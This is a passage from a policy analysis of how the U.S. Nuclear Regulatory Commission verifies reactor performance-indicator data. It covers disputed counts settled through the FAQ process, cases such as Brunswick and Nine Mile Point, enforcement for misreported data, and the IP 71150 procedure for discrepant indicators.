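The loss is greater for indicators that depend on calculations or on records that few people see, such as the Mitigating Systems Performance Index or drill participation. Under the new rules, inspectors look closely when something suggests that the data are wrong, but there is usually no such sign when an indicator is wrongly green. Staff at D.C. Cook had recorded the risk-model error in the corrective action program, so an inspector reading new entries could have noticed it. The high air-sample results at Palisades could not have been found this way because staff had not entered them in the program.

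Marzano similarly argued that the NRC should not judge engineering inspections only by the significance of what they find, because their purpose is to catch weaknesses before equipment fails. King's paper also accepts that inspections have value even when they produce no findings. The Commission followed that reasoning when it kept the team inspection of corrective action programs. But it made the yearly indicator check optional, although that check had also produced few serious findings and was also meant to give the NRC grounds for trusting the licensee's own information.

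The NRC could have replaced the yearly check of all 17 indicators with unannounced checks of a few at each site, chosen at random. The full check was predictable, and it spent as much time on scrams as on numbers that are much easier to get wrong. With random checks, licensees would still have had to keep every record ready, and the results would have shown how often errors occur. These checks would have taken perhaps five or six hours a year at each site.

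### The review due in 2028

The staff plan to finish a review of the new inspection programme by December 2028. The Commission also ordered a broader assessment of how the changes combine with other regulatory reforms, due within 24 months of the final rules under the executive order. It allowed the staff to restore inspections if safety performance declines significantly.

Marzano had asked for a second assessment in December 2029, after a full three-year inspection cycle. Crowell had wanted the staff to explain by the end of 2026 how they would measure the effects, including what would count as evidence of harm. The Commission's memo includes neither request.

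The change to indicator checks will be hard to evaluate in the review. Inspectors will mostly have examined data that already looked doubtful, so the errors they find will be weak evidence about the rest, and many of their checks will not appear in any report. If they find few errors, plants may be reporting accurately or inspectors may have stopped looking. Indicators that stay green will not resolve this, because the reported values may themselves be wrong.

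A random sample would give a clearer answer. If inspectors ran the old check on 300 indicators picked at random from across the country and found no errors, the staff could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of indicators contained an error the check can detect. At about an hour each, the checks would take 300 hours, roughly a quarter of the time the staff's plan allowed for a year of baseline inspection at one two-reactor site.

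## Settling a disputed count

When an inspector recounts an indicator and gets a different number, the licensee may have made a mistake, or may have read the guideline differently where the wording allows both readings. The NRC and the industry settle disagreements over interpretation through the frequently asked questions (FAQ) process, which they also use to amend the guideline and to consider exemptions for individual plants. The rules for the process are in an appendix to the guideline and in the NRC's *Performance Indicator Program*, the manual chapter that governs the indicators.

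The current version of the chapter dates from December 2024, and the NRC's *Table of Contents* (2026) for the manual still listed it in August 2026. According to the NRC's *Change Notice 24-042* (2024), the agency only updated the name of a division and replaced the siren indicator with the one for emergency facilities, so the steps for settling a dispute are the same as in the 2019 version.

### Raising the question

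The inspector first describes the event and the wording in doubt to the official who leads the indicator programme at NRC headquarters. The programme lead consults a branch chief, and other specialists if necessary, and gives the inspector an initial interpretation to discuss with the licensee. An inspector who wants a more formal ruling can submit a feedback form, and the branch chief has to agree to the reply.

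If the licensee still disagrees, it can submit an FAQ. If it does not submit one "in a timely manner", the inspector treats the difference as a discrepancy and considers enforcement. The NRC does not specify how many days count as timely. Following a white paper from May 2013, the Nuclear Energy Institute added advice on submitting FAQs promptly to Revision 7 of the guideline.

While the question is open, the inspector can record it as an unresolved item, the NRC's category for matters on which inspectors need more information to decide whether there was a violation. This keeps the issue on record without accusing the licensee of misreporting, which matters because the NRC may end up agreeing with the licensee.

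Licensees that belong to NEI send their FAQs to its task force, which processes them internally before introducing them to the NRC. Other licensees send theirs directly to the NRC, whose staff can also submit FAQs that apply to several plants. Members of the public can ask questions at the meetings or write to the NRC's Office of Public Affairs, and NRC staff take up the suggestions they think have merit.

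The form for an FAQ asks for:

- the plant, the date of the event, the indicator, and a contact at the licensee and at the NRC;
- the page and lines of the guideline that need interpretation;
- a description of the event;
- an explanation of any disagreement with the NRC's inspectors about the facts;
- earlier FAQs that may be relevant;
- a proposed answer and, where appropriate, new wording for the guideline;
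- whether the question concerns only one site, and when the answer should take effect.

If the dispute is about interpretation, the resident inspector should also phone in to the meeting where the industry introduces the FAQ.

Other parts of the NRC, not the working group, handle questions about a plant's licence conditions and about what licensees must report under NRC rules, even if the answer will change an indicator. This matters most for safety system functional failures, which licensees count from their event reports.

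### From a draft to a final answer

A working group of NRC staff and industry representatives discusses each FAQ at public meetings, unless the FAQ contains security information about a plant. The NRC posts the draft FAQ on its website. The discussion can take several meetings, and participants may revise the draft as they establish the facts.

NRC staff then add a tentative answer and a proposed effective date. The answer normally stays tentative until the next regular meeting so that anyone can comment. After that, the staff publish a final response that includes their reasons.

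If the group has not agreed, typically by the second meeting after the FAQ is introduced, the director of the NRC's Division of Reactor Oversight decides and announces the decision at a public meeting. The NRC calls this step an appeal and describes no further appeal. An earlier version of the chapter, the NRC's *Performance Indicator Program* (2007), also gave a division director the final say. The industry can therefore argue for its reading and prolong the discussion, but it cannot veto an answer.

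The working group can also withdraw a question, and the NRC should then record why. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which operates several reactors, introduced a question about functional failures in October 2012, and it was withdrawn the following January, according to an NRC log.

During a dispute, the licensee still has to report a number every quarter. At Brunswick in North Carolina, the licensee reported a white indicator while it asked for an exemption. In the disputes at Nine Mile Point in New York and at Salem, the licensees followed their own reading of the rule and left the event out. The difference makes sense because the wording clearly covered the Brunswick event, and the licensee was asking the NRC to set the rule aside. But when the meaning of the rule is in dispute, the public may see the more favourable number until the NRC decides.

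### Answers for one plant and answers for all

An FAQ can be site-specific or generic. A site-specific answer settles how to count one event or adapts the rules to an unusual plant design. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) has put some of these in an appendix of plant-specific issues, including one about emergency sirens that lost power during a flood at Fort Calhoun. A generic answer applies to every plant the question covers and usually changes the text of the guideline. An approved answer applies from its effective date. NEI adds it to the next revision if the text needs to change, and the NRC moves the FAQ to its archive.

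Most changes apply only to later data. In September 2011, for example, the working group approved new wording on complicated scrams, effective 1 October. The group made an exception for the answer about the Fort Calhoun sirens, which it approved on 21 September 2011 but applied from the second quarter, for which plants had already reported in July. The NRC can therefore change how a licensee should have counted a past quarter.

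### Nine Mile Point: was the scram complicated?

Just before noon on 6 September 2017, a feedwater control valve closed by itself at Nine Mile Point Unit 1. The water level in the reactor fell, and the reactor scrammed automatically. The level then fell low enough to make the main steam isolation valves close, which cut the reactor off from its turbine and main condenser. Operators normally control pressure after a scram by sending steam around the turbine to the main condenser. Because that route was closed, they started an emergency condenser, a backup system for removing heat from the reactor. About six minutes after the isolation valves closed, the operators reopened them, and less than a minute later they took the emergency condenser out of service.

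The plant did not count the scram as complicated, but the resident inspectors thought it should have. The NRC's *FAQ 20-01* includes arguments from both sides, who agreed on the facts but disagreed about the last of six questions that the guideline uses to classify scrams at boiling water reactors. This question asks whether, after the initial disturbance, the reactor's pressure or water level or the pressure in the surrounding containment met the conditions for entering an emergency procedure. A note explains that a scram is uncomplicated if operators did not need procedures beyond the normal scram response.

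The inspectors pointed out that the plant's emergency procedure told operators to control pressure with the turbine bypass valves. Those valves were unavailable, so the operators had to spend extra time using what the procedure called an "alternate pressure control system". The inspectors also cited FAQ 18-01, which defined the initial disturbance. Under that ruling, a relief valve that opens briefly does not make a scram complicated, but repeated or sustained use of relief valves after the steam isolation valves close falls outside the initial disturbance.

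Exelon, which ran the plant, argued that:

- operators entered the emergency procedure only because of low water level, which is normal after a scram;
- pressure afterwards peaked at 1,005 pounds per square inch, below the 1,080 that would have required entry;
- operators used only the three procedures they use after any scram, two of which provided for the emergency condenser;
- another question in the guideline includes this type of condenser in the normal pressure control system;
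- no relief valves opened.

NRC staff proposed an answer in Exelon's favour after consulting the resident inspectors and operator licensing specialists. They found that the procedures named the emergency condenser alongside the bypass valves, and that using it had not taken the operators extra time. They did not apply FAQ 18-01 because it took effect after the event. The scram still counted as unplanned but not as complicated.

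A single complicated scram leaves the indicator green, so the classification would have mattered only if the plant had another within the year. When the answer took effect on 24 June 2020, the scram had been outside the four-quarter period for about two years.

Exelon had marked the FAQ as not site-specific, but the staff limited their answer to this event and saw no need to revise the guideline. They also warned against applying the answer to other scrams in which operators needed the emergency condenser, so an inspector with a similar case would have to ask again. This limit is hard to reconcile with their reasons, since the plant's procedures would presumably allow the condenser after the next such scram too.

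### Brunswick: a leak without warning

At 2:19 p.m. on 28 March 2019, a one-inch pipe coupling broke all the way round at Brunswick Unit 1, which was running at full power. Steam escaped into the containment. Operators could not isolate the break, so they reduced power, shut down the reactor at 4:03 p.m. and lowered its pressure to stop the leak. The licensee, Duke Energy, recorded leakage every four hours:

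| Time of reading | Leakage, gallons per minute | Share of the 25-gallon limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 p.m. | 8.3 | 33 percent |
| 8 p.m. | 11.51 | 46 percent |
| Midnight | 13.93 | 56 percent |

The midnight reading passed 50 percent and turned the indicator white. At 2:38 a.m. the reactor reached a condition in which the leakage measurement no longer applied. Duke was required to take readings only every eight hours. If it had taken them at 4 a.m., noon and 8 p.m., its highest reading would have been 46 percent and the indicator would have stayed green.

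Duke asked the NRC to leave the leak out of the indicator. According to the NRC's *NEI 99-02 FAQ 19-02* (2019), the company argued that the indicator was meant to show whether a licensee finds and repairs small leaks before they grow. Leakage at Brunswick had been low and stable until the coupling failed. Hydrogen had made the coupling brittle over about 30 years, so it broke without leaking first. Duke considered the inspection that follows a white indicator partly redundant, because it had replaced all the susceptible couplings in both reactors and the NRC had already reviewed the event and decided against a special inspection. It also warned that counting such leaks could encourage operators to reduce pressure in a less controlled way to keep the reading down.

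Duke had some support for its account of the indicator's purpose. It quoted a 2013 NRC staff paper that described the indicator as a way to draw attention to plants that had found leaks but not fixed them promptly. The senior resident inspector said Duke's facts appeared correct and had no other comment.

The NRC refused the exemption. The guideline counted any leakage measurement made by the licensed method, with no exception for sudden leaks. The staff also relied on the indicator's technical basis, which gives its objective as monitoring the integrity of the coolant system. They reasoned that an actual leak is a breach of that system, however quickly operators respond.

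The staff kept the March result white and declined to consider whether the extra inspection was worthwhile. That question had no bearing on the indicator's colour, and they could address it later by departing from the Action Matrix if necessary. They were right to keep the two questions separate. If the NRC had excluded the leak because the follow-up seemed unnecessary, the published number would have combined a measurement with a judgement about the licensee's response, and readers could not have compared it with other plants' numbers.

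### Salem: when is a reactor critical?

The Salem dispute was about whether the reactor was critical when operators tripped it in November 2003 after a control rod dropped. Both sides argued from Revision 2 of the guideline, which the NRC quotes in its archived answer.

The inspectors relied on a passage that included scrams caused by equipment failures and scrams required by abnormal procedures. They thought the indicator should count every scram caused by an unplanned disturbance that began while the reactor was critical. They noted that many disturbances can push a reactor below critical before the scram. If a licensee could leave out those scrams, it might exclude events the indicator was meant to cover.

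PSEG, the licensee, relied on the indicator's definition, which covered scrams "while critical", and on a rule that the reactor must be critical at the moment of the scram. It also cited a note that a dropped rod is not itself a scram. According to its review of the event, two senior crew members had known the reactor was subcritical.

One passage that PSEG cited arguably supported the inspectors. Under the guideline, a reactor becomes critical when a licensed operator declares it critical, and operators had done so about four hours before the trip. The NRC still decided not to count the scram, because the operators had determined that the reactor was subcritical before they tripped it. Its brief answer does not address the inspectors' concern about disturbances that make a reactor subcritical on their own.

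The ruling lowered the scram count by one. At 7,800 critical hours, one scram adds 0.9 to the indicator, almost a third of the value at which it turns white. But the NRC did not post its answer until 28 April 2005, when the event would no longer have affected the plant's current value.

### How many questions, and how long they take

The NRC and the industry have far fewer questions to settle than they did in the early years. The NRC numbered its answers in sequence, reaching 296 by December 2001, about two years after it began, and 488 by October 2011. Its archive lists 53 entries that Revision 8 incorporated, almost all of which received their numbers between 2013 and 2023. The rate fell from well over 100 questions a year to about 19 and then about five. By July 2025, the *Approved FAQ Log* (2025) of NEI's Reactor Oversight Process (ROP) Task Force contained only two more.

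Some decline was likely, because the guideline now covers many of the basic points that early questions raised, and plants have fewer scrams. But an inspector's check can start a dispute, and most checks are now optional, so the number of questions may fall further even if licensees misread the guideline as often as before.

Once a licensee formally raises a question, the working group usually answers it within months. The longer delays in recent cases came before that:

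| Question | Event | Introduced or submitted | Answer took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunswick leak | 28 March 2019 | 22 May 2019 | 31 July 2019 |
| Nine Mile Point scram | 6 September 2017 | 22 January 2020 | 24 June 2020 |
| Turkey Point radiation dose alarm | 16 September 2023 | 26 March 2025 | 10 July 2025 |

The Brunswick question took ten weeks to settle after it was submitted, though it had a tentative answer by 19 June, according to the ROP Task Force's *FAQ/Whitepaper Log* (2019). The Nine Mile Point question was introduced in January, according to NEI's *FAQ Log* (2020). It took five months to settle, by which time more than two years had passed since the scram. At Turkey Point in Florida, the form, the NRC's *FAQ 25-01* (2025), came 18 months after the alarm.

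Some questions take longer. The industry introduced one in August 2012, and the working group discussed it at four more meetings before NRC staff responded in March 2013. The group typically met once a month in 2007 but about every two months by 2024, so each postponement now causes a longer delay.

When an indicator covers four quarters, settling a dispute late can correct the historical record but not the plant's current rating. For example, a white result that should have led to an inspection in 2018 is of little use if it is confirmed in 2020. A licensee near a threshold therefore has little reason to settle the dispute quickly unless the inspector makes clear that the alternative is enforcement.

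### Which way the answers go

Nobody can calculate how often licensees win from the NRC's lists, because they give the subject of each question but not the result. The NRC's and NEI's records do describe the outcome of several disputed events at named plants:

| Left out of the count in question | Counted |
|---|---|
| Salem, trip during tests, 2003 | Wolf Creek, scram judged complicated, 2010 ruling |
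| Oconee, shutdown at normal rod speed, 2004 | Brunswick, coolant leak, 2019 |
| Brunswick, scram judged uncomplicated, 2008 | |
| Robinson, scram judged uncomplicated, 2011 ruling | |
| Nine Mile Point, scram judged uncomplicated, 2017 | |

In five of these seven cases, the decision kept the indicator lower. That is weak evidence of a bias towards licensees, because seven cases are few and a licensee that expects to lose can accept the inspector's reading without submitting a form. The NRC has also ruled against plants it did not name, as in the 2001 case where it decided that a power reduction and the scram that followed both counted.

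Some licensees ask for an exception rather than an interpretation. In at least five other entries in the Revision 8 list, licensees requested an exemption or asked to leave out a scram. In one, the operator of Turkey Point asked the NRC not to count a scram caused by a lightning strike, according to the ROP Task Force's *FAQ/Whitepaper Log* (2023). The NRC had ruled after the 2003 blackout that scrams caused by the grid do count.

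The generic answers have loosened the definitions in some cases and tightened them in others. One allowed plants to stop monitoring the downtime of low-risk equipment in the Mitigating Systems Performance Index, while another limited how long they could leave large errors in their risk models. FAQ 18-01 did both by excusing the brief opening of a relief valve but not repeated use.

The process has clarified the complicated scrams indicator less well than most others. Of 30 questions listed in Revision 7, 20 led to changes in the text, three were withdrawn and seven were decided without new wording. Five of those seven concerned complicated scrams. In Revision 8, 11 of the 53 entries concern complicated scrams, counting Nine Mile Point, which the NRC's list assigns to another indicator. The indicator needs no calculation, but it has produced as many questions as the five versions of the Mitigating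 Systems Performance Index combined.

### Should the industry publish the rulebook?

A shared guideline has advantages. Plant staff know how equipment and procedures work in practice, and can point out wording that would give different counts at similar plants. Inspectors and licensees use the same text, so an inspector cannot invent a stricter definition after an event. The NRC also publishes its reasons, so readers can see, for example, why the Brunswick leak counted.

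The NRC also needs the industry's cooperation because reporting is voluntary. The agency says this is why it stays in continual contact with the working group when it considers a new indicator or a major change to an existing one. Such a change may also require a trial at a sample of plants and new federal approval to collect the data, which can take about nine months.

The concern is that the companies being measured help write the definitions. NEI's task force sees its members' questions before the NRC does, and the industry typically drafts the FAQs that put agreed changes into the guideline. Licensees benefit directly from a definition that excludes an event, and no group of comparable size and expertise attends the meetings to argue for a stricter count. NRC staff have to make that argument while also keeping the voluntary system working.

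NEI's latest proposal is a good test of this concern. In April, Riti (2026) asked the NRC on NEI's behalf, in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, to abolish the indicator for complicated scrams. That indicator had replaced one for scrams with loss of normal heat removal, which had also caused many disputes. Riti noted that four of the eight FAQs since 2022 concerned complicated scrams, and the NRC's lists confirm that count. He also argued that the indicator's threshold is not based on a risk calculation and that inspectors already follow up every unplanned scram. If the NRC agrees, an FAQ will put the change into effect until the next revision of the guideline.

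Riti is right that the definition causes persistent trouble, but the thresholds contradict his claim that the complicated-scram indicator does not materially change the NRC's response. Suppose a reactor has two scrams in 7,800 critical hours, both complicated. Its scram rate is 1.8, which is green, but its complicated-scram indicator is 2, which is white. The plant moves to Column 2 and gets an extra inspection. Without that indicator, it would stay in Column 1 unless inspectors made a serious enough finding.

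The joint process does not by itself give the industry control of the outcome. At Brunswick the NRC rejected a large licensee's detailed request because the definition was clear, and the director can overrule the working group. The risk of industry control is greater when the wording is vague or when the industry proposes removing a definition. The NRC could make drift in the definitions easier to detect by adding a column to its public list of FAQs that shows whether each answer added an event to the count, removed one, or changed the rule for everyone.

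## What happens when a reported number is wrong

A licensee must correct a reported number when a recount or a ruling on the guideline shows that it was wrong. Any further consequences depend mainly on whether the correct number would have changed the indicator's colour, who found the error, and whether it was deliberate. They range from an entry in the plant's corrective action program to an order suspending its licence, but under the NRC's rules most honest errors lead to one of the milder consequences.

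### Errors the licensee finds first

The licensee sends the NRC corrected data and records the error in its corrective action program so that its own staff look for the cause. If an engineer took outage dates from the wrong log, for instance, the same mistake may affect the data for other quarters.

Whether the NRC also takes enforcement action depends partly on timing. The agency explains its approach in its Enforcement Policy. In *Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy*, Chairman Wright approved the latest revision, with some edits unrelated to indicator data. The NRC (2026) announced in the Federal Register that the revision took effect on 27 February, and its summary of the changes does not mention indicator data.

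Under the policy, the NRC generally takes no action over an error that the licensee promptly finds and corrects before the agency relies on the number or asks about it. If the licensee corrects the error later, the NRC normally takes some enforcement action. The NRC also considers how easy the error was to detect and who found it.

If a licensee reports its figures on 21 April and corrects them three days later, the NRC will probably not pursue the error. It is likely to do so if an inspector finds in December that the licensee misclassified a generator outage, because by then the NRC has used the wrong value in several quarterly reviews of the plant.

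If new information shows that a reported number was wrong, the NRC does not normally cite the licensee, provided the number was right based on the information available at the time and the licensee corrects it when it learns of the problem. If the licensee realises that an earlier report was wrong and does not correct it, the NRC may treat the original error as more serious.

The reporting guideline is hard to reconcile with this rule, because it lets a plant delay correcting smaller risk-model errors in the Mitigating Systems Performance Index even if the correct result would be white. A licensee that delays the correction is following the guideline but knowingly leaving a wrong number on the NRC's website.

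### Severity levels

The NRC gives most violations at operating reactors a colour based on their safety significance. It gives violations of the rule on accurate information a severity level instead, from IV (the least serious) to I, because they affect the agency's ability to oversee the plant rather than the plant itself. It calls this system traditional enforcement. Anything less serious than Level IV is a minor violation. According to the policy, even inadvertent reporting failures matter, because the NRC and licensees depend on accurate records to monitor compliance.

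The policy includes examples for indicator data:

| Error | Severity level |
|---|---|
| The licensee reported green, but the correct colour was white | IV |
| The licensee left a reporting code off an event report, which may have affected its indicator data | IV |
| The licensee reported green or white, but the correct colour was yellow or red | III |
| The licensee reported yellow, but the correct colour was red | III |

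The policy has no example for an error that leaves the indicator's colour unchanged. Such an error would normally be a minor violation, or no violation if it was not material.

Leaving out one scram can be a Level IV or a Level III violation, depending on how it changes the indicator's color. If a reactor had four scrams in 7,000 critical hours and the licensee reported three, the indicator should have been 4.0 (white) instead of the reported 3.0 (green), and the violation is Level IV. If another reactor had three scrams in only 3,000 critical hours and the licensee reported two, the indicator should have been 7.0 (yellow) instead of the reported 4.7 (white), and the violation is Level III.

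The difference roughly matches the inspection each plant avoided, since a yellow indicator brings a deeper inspection than a white one. Level IV is still arguably lenient for a hidden white result, because the policy typically reserves that level for interference that probably would not have changed an NRC decision, and here the plant missed an inspection it should have had.

The NRC normally handles a Level IV violation as a non-cited violation. At a plant whose corrective action program the NRC considers adequate, the conditions are that:

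- the licensee puts the violation into the program;
- it complies with the rule again within a reasonable time;
- the violation was not wilful;
- if the violation repeats an earlier one that the licensee failed to fix properly, the licensee found it rather than the NRC.

The inspector describes the violation briefly in an inspection report. The licensee pays no fine and does not have to reply, though it may write to dispute the violation. If an honest error hid a white result, the main consequence is therefore the extra inspection that the white result should have triggered.

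If the licensee does not meet the conditions, the NRC normally issues a notice of violation. The licensee must then explain in writing why the violation occurred, what it has done about it and when it will fully comply. For violations at Level III and above, the NRC normally offers a conference or a chance to respond in writing before it decides, and it may impose a fine.

In a 2012 inspection report, the NRC listed indicator verification among the areas where inspectors found problems at one plant. The report covered three months and recorded five green non-cited violations and one Level IV violation. The Level IV violation was probably for the indicator data, because the NRC rates equipment problems by colour rather than severity level.

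At the Clinton plant in Illinois, the drill performance indicator turned white because emergency staff had failed more than 10 percent of their tasks. The licensee had also made an error in evaluating the indicator. By June 2001, when the NRC wrote to the licensee, performance had improved and the indicator was green again (NRC, 2001). The NRC still carried out a supplemental inspection of both the poor performance and the error.

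### Failing to notice and falsifying

Under the policy for event reports, the NRC does not normally cite a licensee for failing to report a condition that the licensee was unaware of. It normally does if the licensee knew the facts but did not realise that it had to report them. This distinction affects the count of safety system functional failures.

A wilful violation is one that involves deliberate wrongdoing or careless disregard for the requirements. The NRC's Office of Investigations establishes the facts, and the agency's lawyers decide whether the violation was wilful. The NRC typically rates wilful violations at Level III or higher. If a licensee official knowingly supplies false information, the level depends on what the NRC would have done with the truth:

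- Level II if it would probably have reconsidered a regulatory position or opened a substantial further inquiry;
- Level I if it would probably have ordered a shutdown or other immediate action.

The same levels apply if the official acted with careless disregard for whether the information was accurate. If a plant manager told staff to reclassify a generator outage to keep the Mitigating Systems Performance Index green, the violation would typically be at least Level III. It could reach Level II, depending on whether the inspection that follows a white indicator counts as a substantial further inquiry. The policy's examples leave this unclear.

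If a low-level employee acted alone, the NRC may be more lenient and treat the violation as non-cited, provided that the licensee found it, promptly told the agency and took significant remedial action, and that poor supervision was not the cause. The director of the Office of Enforcement must approve this. In the most serious cases, the NRC can modify, suspend or revoke a licence, and the Department of Justice may consider prosecution.

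### When the NRC takes over an indicator

Enforcement penalises an error but does not ensure that the next number will be right. The NRC has a separate procedure for that, IP 71150, which it first issued in September 2000. The NRC's current version, *Discrepant or Unreported Performance Indicator Data* (2026), took effect on 1 July.

Either a major or a recurring discrepancy can trigger the procedure. A discrepancy is major if correcting it would move the indicator across a threshold, which might change the NRC's response under the Action Matrix. It is recurring if the licensee fails to resolve identified discrepancies several times within four quarters, even if they don't affect the indicator's colour. For example, a licensee would qualify if, quarter after quarter, it counted only repair time as generator downtime after inspectors had pointed out the mistake.

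An error that hides a white result is "major" under IP 71150 but only Level IV under the Enforcement Policy. The NRC uses the "major" label to decide whether it needs to step in to get a reliable number, and the severity level to decide how to treat the licensee.

The regional office must first try to resolve the problem promptly with the licensee, for example through the FAQ process. It can start the procedure if the problem remains unresolved or suggests weaknesses in how the licensee collects or reports data. A single mistake that the licensee corrects promptly would not normally qualify.

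The region can also use the procedure when a licensee submits no data. Reporting is voluntary, but if a licensee stopped, the NRC would collect the numbers itself or inspect the plant more.

The 2026 revision of the NRC's *Discrepant or Unreported Performance Indicator Data* made the procedure easier to start. Under the 2019 version, the region also had to lose confidence in the licensee's ability to report, and its letter to the licensee had to say so. The letter now says only that the NRC has identified a potential major or recurring discrepancy, or missing data. Regional managers may be more willing to send it because it is less accusatory.

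In the same letter, the NRC tells the licensee that it will inspect the data and change the NRC's public website. On the site, the NRC replaces the indicator's colour with grey and a "D", for discrepant, and adds a note that the indicator is under review. The "D" still appeared in the legend of the NRC's *Quarterly Performance Summary* in August 2026.

The NRC then chooses between collecting the data itself and inspecting the plant more. Collecting the data may mean reviewing every relevant record instead of a sample. This is easy for the scram indicator, but for the Mitigating Systems Performance Index it could mean reconstructing three years of outages, failures and equipment starts.

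If collecting the data is not practical, the region adds inspections of whatever the indicator was meant to measure and repeats them as often as needed to make up for the missing data. It can do this work in a short period or spread it out. The NRC gives no standard number of hours because the cases vary so much.

Inspectors record any findings or apparent violations in a report, along with their causes and the licensee's planned corrections. If the licensee appears to have broken the accuracy rule, the NRC sends a "choice letter" with the report, which normally allows the licensee to respond in writing or at a conference before the NRC decides on enforcement.

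After the inspection, the NRC recalculates the indicator if necessary and gives it the appropriate colour. The NRC keeps control of the indicator until the licensee has found and corrected the cause, the data are correct, and the NRC has verified that the licensee can report accurately. A second letter then ends the process.

The NRC can use IP 71150 for data that no longer affect an indicator's current value, which partly makes up for the guideline's limit on how far back licensees must correct old data. Inspectors following up a white indicator or finding can also use parts of the procedure to determine whether bad reporting contributed to the plant's problems.

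The 2026 revision weakened the follow-up for indicators that leave the process. In the 2019 version, they returned to yearly verification. The new version no longer includes that verification and mentions no later checks. A licensee whose data were unreliable enough for the NRC to take over will therefore usually face no scheduled recount of the same indicator, except in emergency preparedness, where inspectors still check every two years.

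### The Davis-Besse sirens

The NRC used IP 71150 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for a problem involving the old indicator for warning sirens. A routine test on 7 May 2004 showed that the Ottawa County Sheriff's Office could not activate 49 sirens near the plant. According to the NRC, the office had been unable to do so since 27 April. The agency was also concerned that the office could go about 30 days before a test without knowing it had lost this ability.

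Inspectors completed a special inspection of the siren indicator data on 29 October 2004. The resulting letter, the NRC's *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station Special Emergency Preparedness Inspection* (2005), reported apparent violations and a preliminary white finding. One apparent violation concerned the federal rule on emergency plans and was connected with the siren failure.

The NRC also put the siren indicator into the discrepant process, inspected the data and determined that the correct colour was white, according to its *Performance Indicators Clarifying Notes*. In June 2005, while the case was open, the NRC revised IP 71150 to clarify when the process should begin and end and how regions should decide whether an indicator was discrepant.

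The follow-up inspection ended on 21 October 2005, almost a year after the inspection of the data. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station White Finding and Violation* (2005), it covered the white finding, a violation and the discrepant data together, so the reporting problem became part of a larger case about emergency preparedness.

The public could learn little about the error from the website. The clarifying note gives the corrected colour but not the value the company had reported, what it had got wrong or when the process began. When the NRC last updated the page, in March 2021, the note still described the process as under way. The agency had probably neglected the page, which also listed reactors that had closed years before.

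### Reporting errors and the 2026 screening rules

On 18 May 2026, the NRC changed how inspectors decide whether a problem is serious enough to be a finding. The NRC's *Issue Screening* (2026) eliminated the general questions and examples and moved the decision into the guidance for each type of problem, with the aim of making it less subjective. The NRC also revised its instructions for writing inspection reports to match, according to its *Change Notice 26-021* (2026).

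The new criteria probably leave more small problems out of the reports. For example, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a problem that makes a reactor trip more likely is now minor if it caused no loss of a support system, such as cooling water, and did not make such a loss more likely.

These criteria do not apply to inaccurate indicator data. Under the NRC's *Issue Screening Directions* (2026), inspectors compare a failure to provide complete and accurate information with the examples in the Enforcement Policy. Reporting green when the correct colour was white is still a Level IV violation, which inspectors should document.

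The same error also departs from the industry guideline, so it could be a separate finding, rated by colour. If that finding would be green or minor, inspectors by default pursue only the accuracy violation. If it might be white or worse, a panel of NRC managers decides which to pursue.

The change does affect reporting errors indirectly. The NRC treats a defect in a standby pump as minor if the pump could still have done its job without repairs or other measures. The count of safety system functional failures depends on much the same judgement. If the licensee's engineers wrongly conclude that the pump would have worked, and the inspector accepts their analysis, the indicator omits the failure. The inspection report may omit the defect too, which would leave readers no reason to question the indicator.

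Small reporting errors were already hard for the public to see because inspectors do not routinely describe minor violations, although they may list the licensee's corrective action record among the documents they reviewed. Inspectors now do not have to record many of their indicator checks either, so the public may see only the licensee's comment that it has revised its data, and will not know whether the licensee or an inspector found the mistake.

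The NRC also allows inspectors to stop work on an issue without resolving it when the requirements are ambiguous, resolving it would take considerable effort, and the issue could be no worse than green or Level IV. Managers review open issues every week to consider whether work on them should stop. The NRC suggests considering this sooner for inspections budgeted at an hour or two, which is about the time inspectors used to have for each indicator. Inspectors are not supposed to stop merely because the licensee disagrees.

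If the guideline's wording is unclear, the NRC could drop the question of whether a result the licensee reported as green should have been white. The inspection report would record that decision, and the licensee's number would stand. Under IP 71150, however, the same suspected error is major, and the region is supposed to try to resolve it. Neither document tells inspectors which course to take. The FAQ process is better for indicators because its answer can settle the definition for every plant, while a dropped question leaves the next inspector with the same problem.

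## What verification has found and what it cannot show

Inspectors have rarely caught a licensee reporting the wrong colour for a performance indicator. The NRC started counting these errors soon after the Reactor Oversight Process began, and five of its reports up to 2013 show no more than two a year. These counts are good evidence that large mistakes were rare in the data inspectors could check, but much weaker evidence about small mistakes. They also cannot show whether a plant with accurate green indicators is performing well.

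### Errors that changed a colour

In *ROP Performance Metrics* (2000), the NRC asked its regional offices to report every threshold-crossing discrepancy that inspectors found during verification. It expected few and planned to use the first year as a benchmark. By 2013 it also counted indicators that it had taken over under IP 71150, and it aimed for fewer than three cases a year.

The first year's count comes from the NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Performance Metrics*. *Reactor Oversight Process Annual Performance Metric Report for Calendar Year 2009* (Franovich, 2010) reported no errors for that year. The later counts come from successive editions of the NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Metrics*.

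| Period | Errors that crossed a threshold | Where |
|---|---|---|
| April 2000 to March 2001 | 2 | Plants not named |
| 2009 | 0 | |
| 2010 | 2 | Wolf Creek, Kansas |
| 2012 | 1 | Robinson, South Carolina |
| 2013 | 1 | Susquehanna Unit 2, Pennsylvania |

The series has gaps. Franovich showed the years 2005 to 2008 only in a chart, and described an improving trend since 2006. For 2011 the NRC reported that the indicator programme had met all its targets. The agency suspended its self-assessment for 2014 to work on improving the process, it said. By 2022 its metric for the programme covered the reporting and posting of data, and the NRC's *Calendar Year 2022 Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Metric Overview and Report* lists it as "Not Evaluated". The NRC explained that posting had improved, that the metric had problems, and that staff might revise or drop it.

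The errors at Robinson and Susquehanna both involved indicators that require judgement. Robinson's licensee misreported its safety system functional failures. According to the NRC, by the time inspectors documented the error in July 2012, the white value was outside the four quarters that counted. Susquehanna's error concerned complicated scrams. The NRC recorded that the correction helped turn the indicator white for the last quarter of 2012, and that the inspection report followed in May 2013.

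### Why the count was so low

Inspectors found a total of four errors that changed an indicator's colour in 2009, 2010, 2012 and 2013. The country had 104 reactors around that time, according to *The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process* (2011), a review by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. With 11 indicators for each reactor, plus those for whole sites, inspectors made more than 1,100 checks a year. They found roughly one such error in every 1,100 checks.

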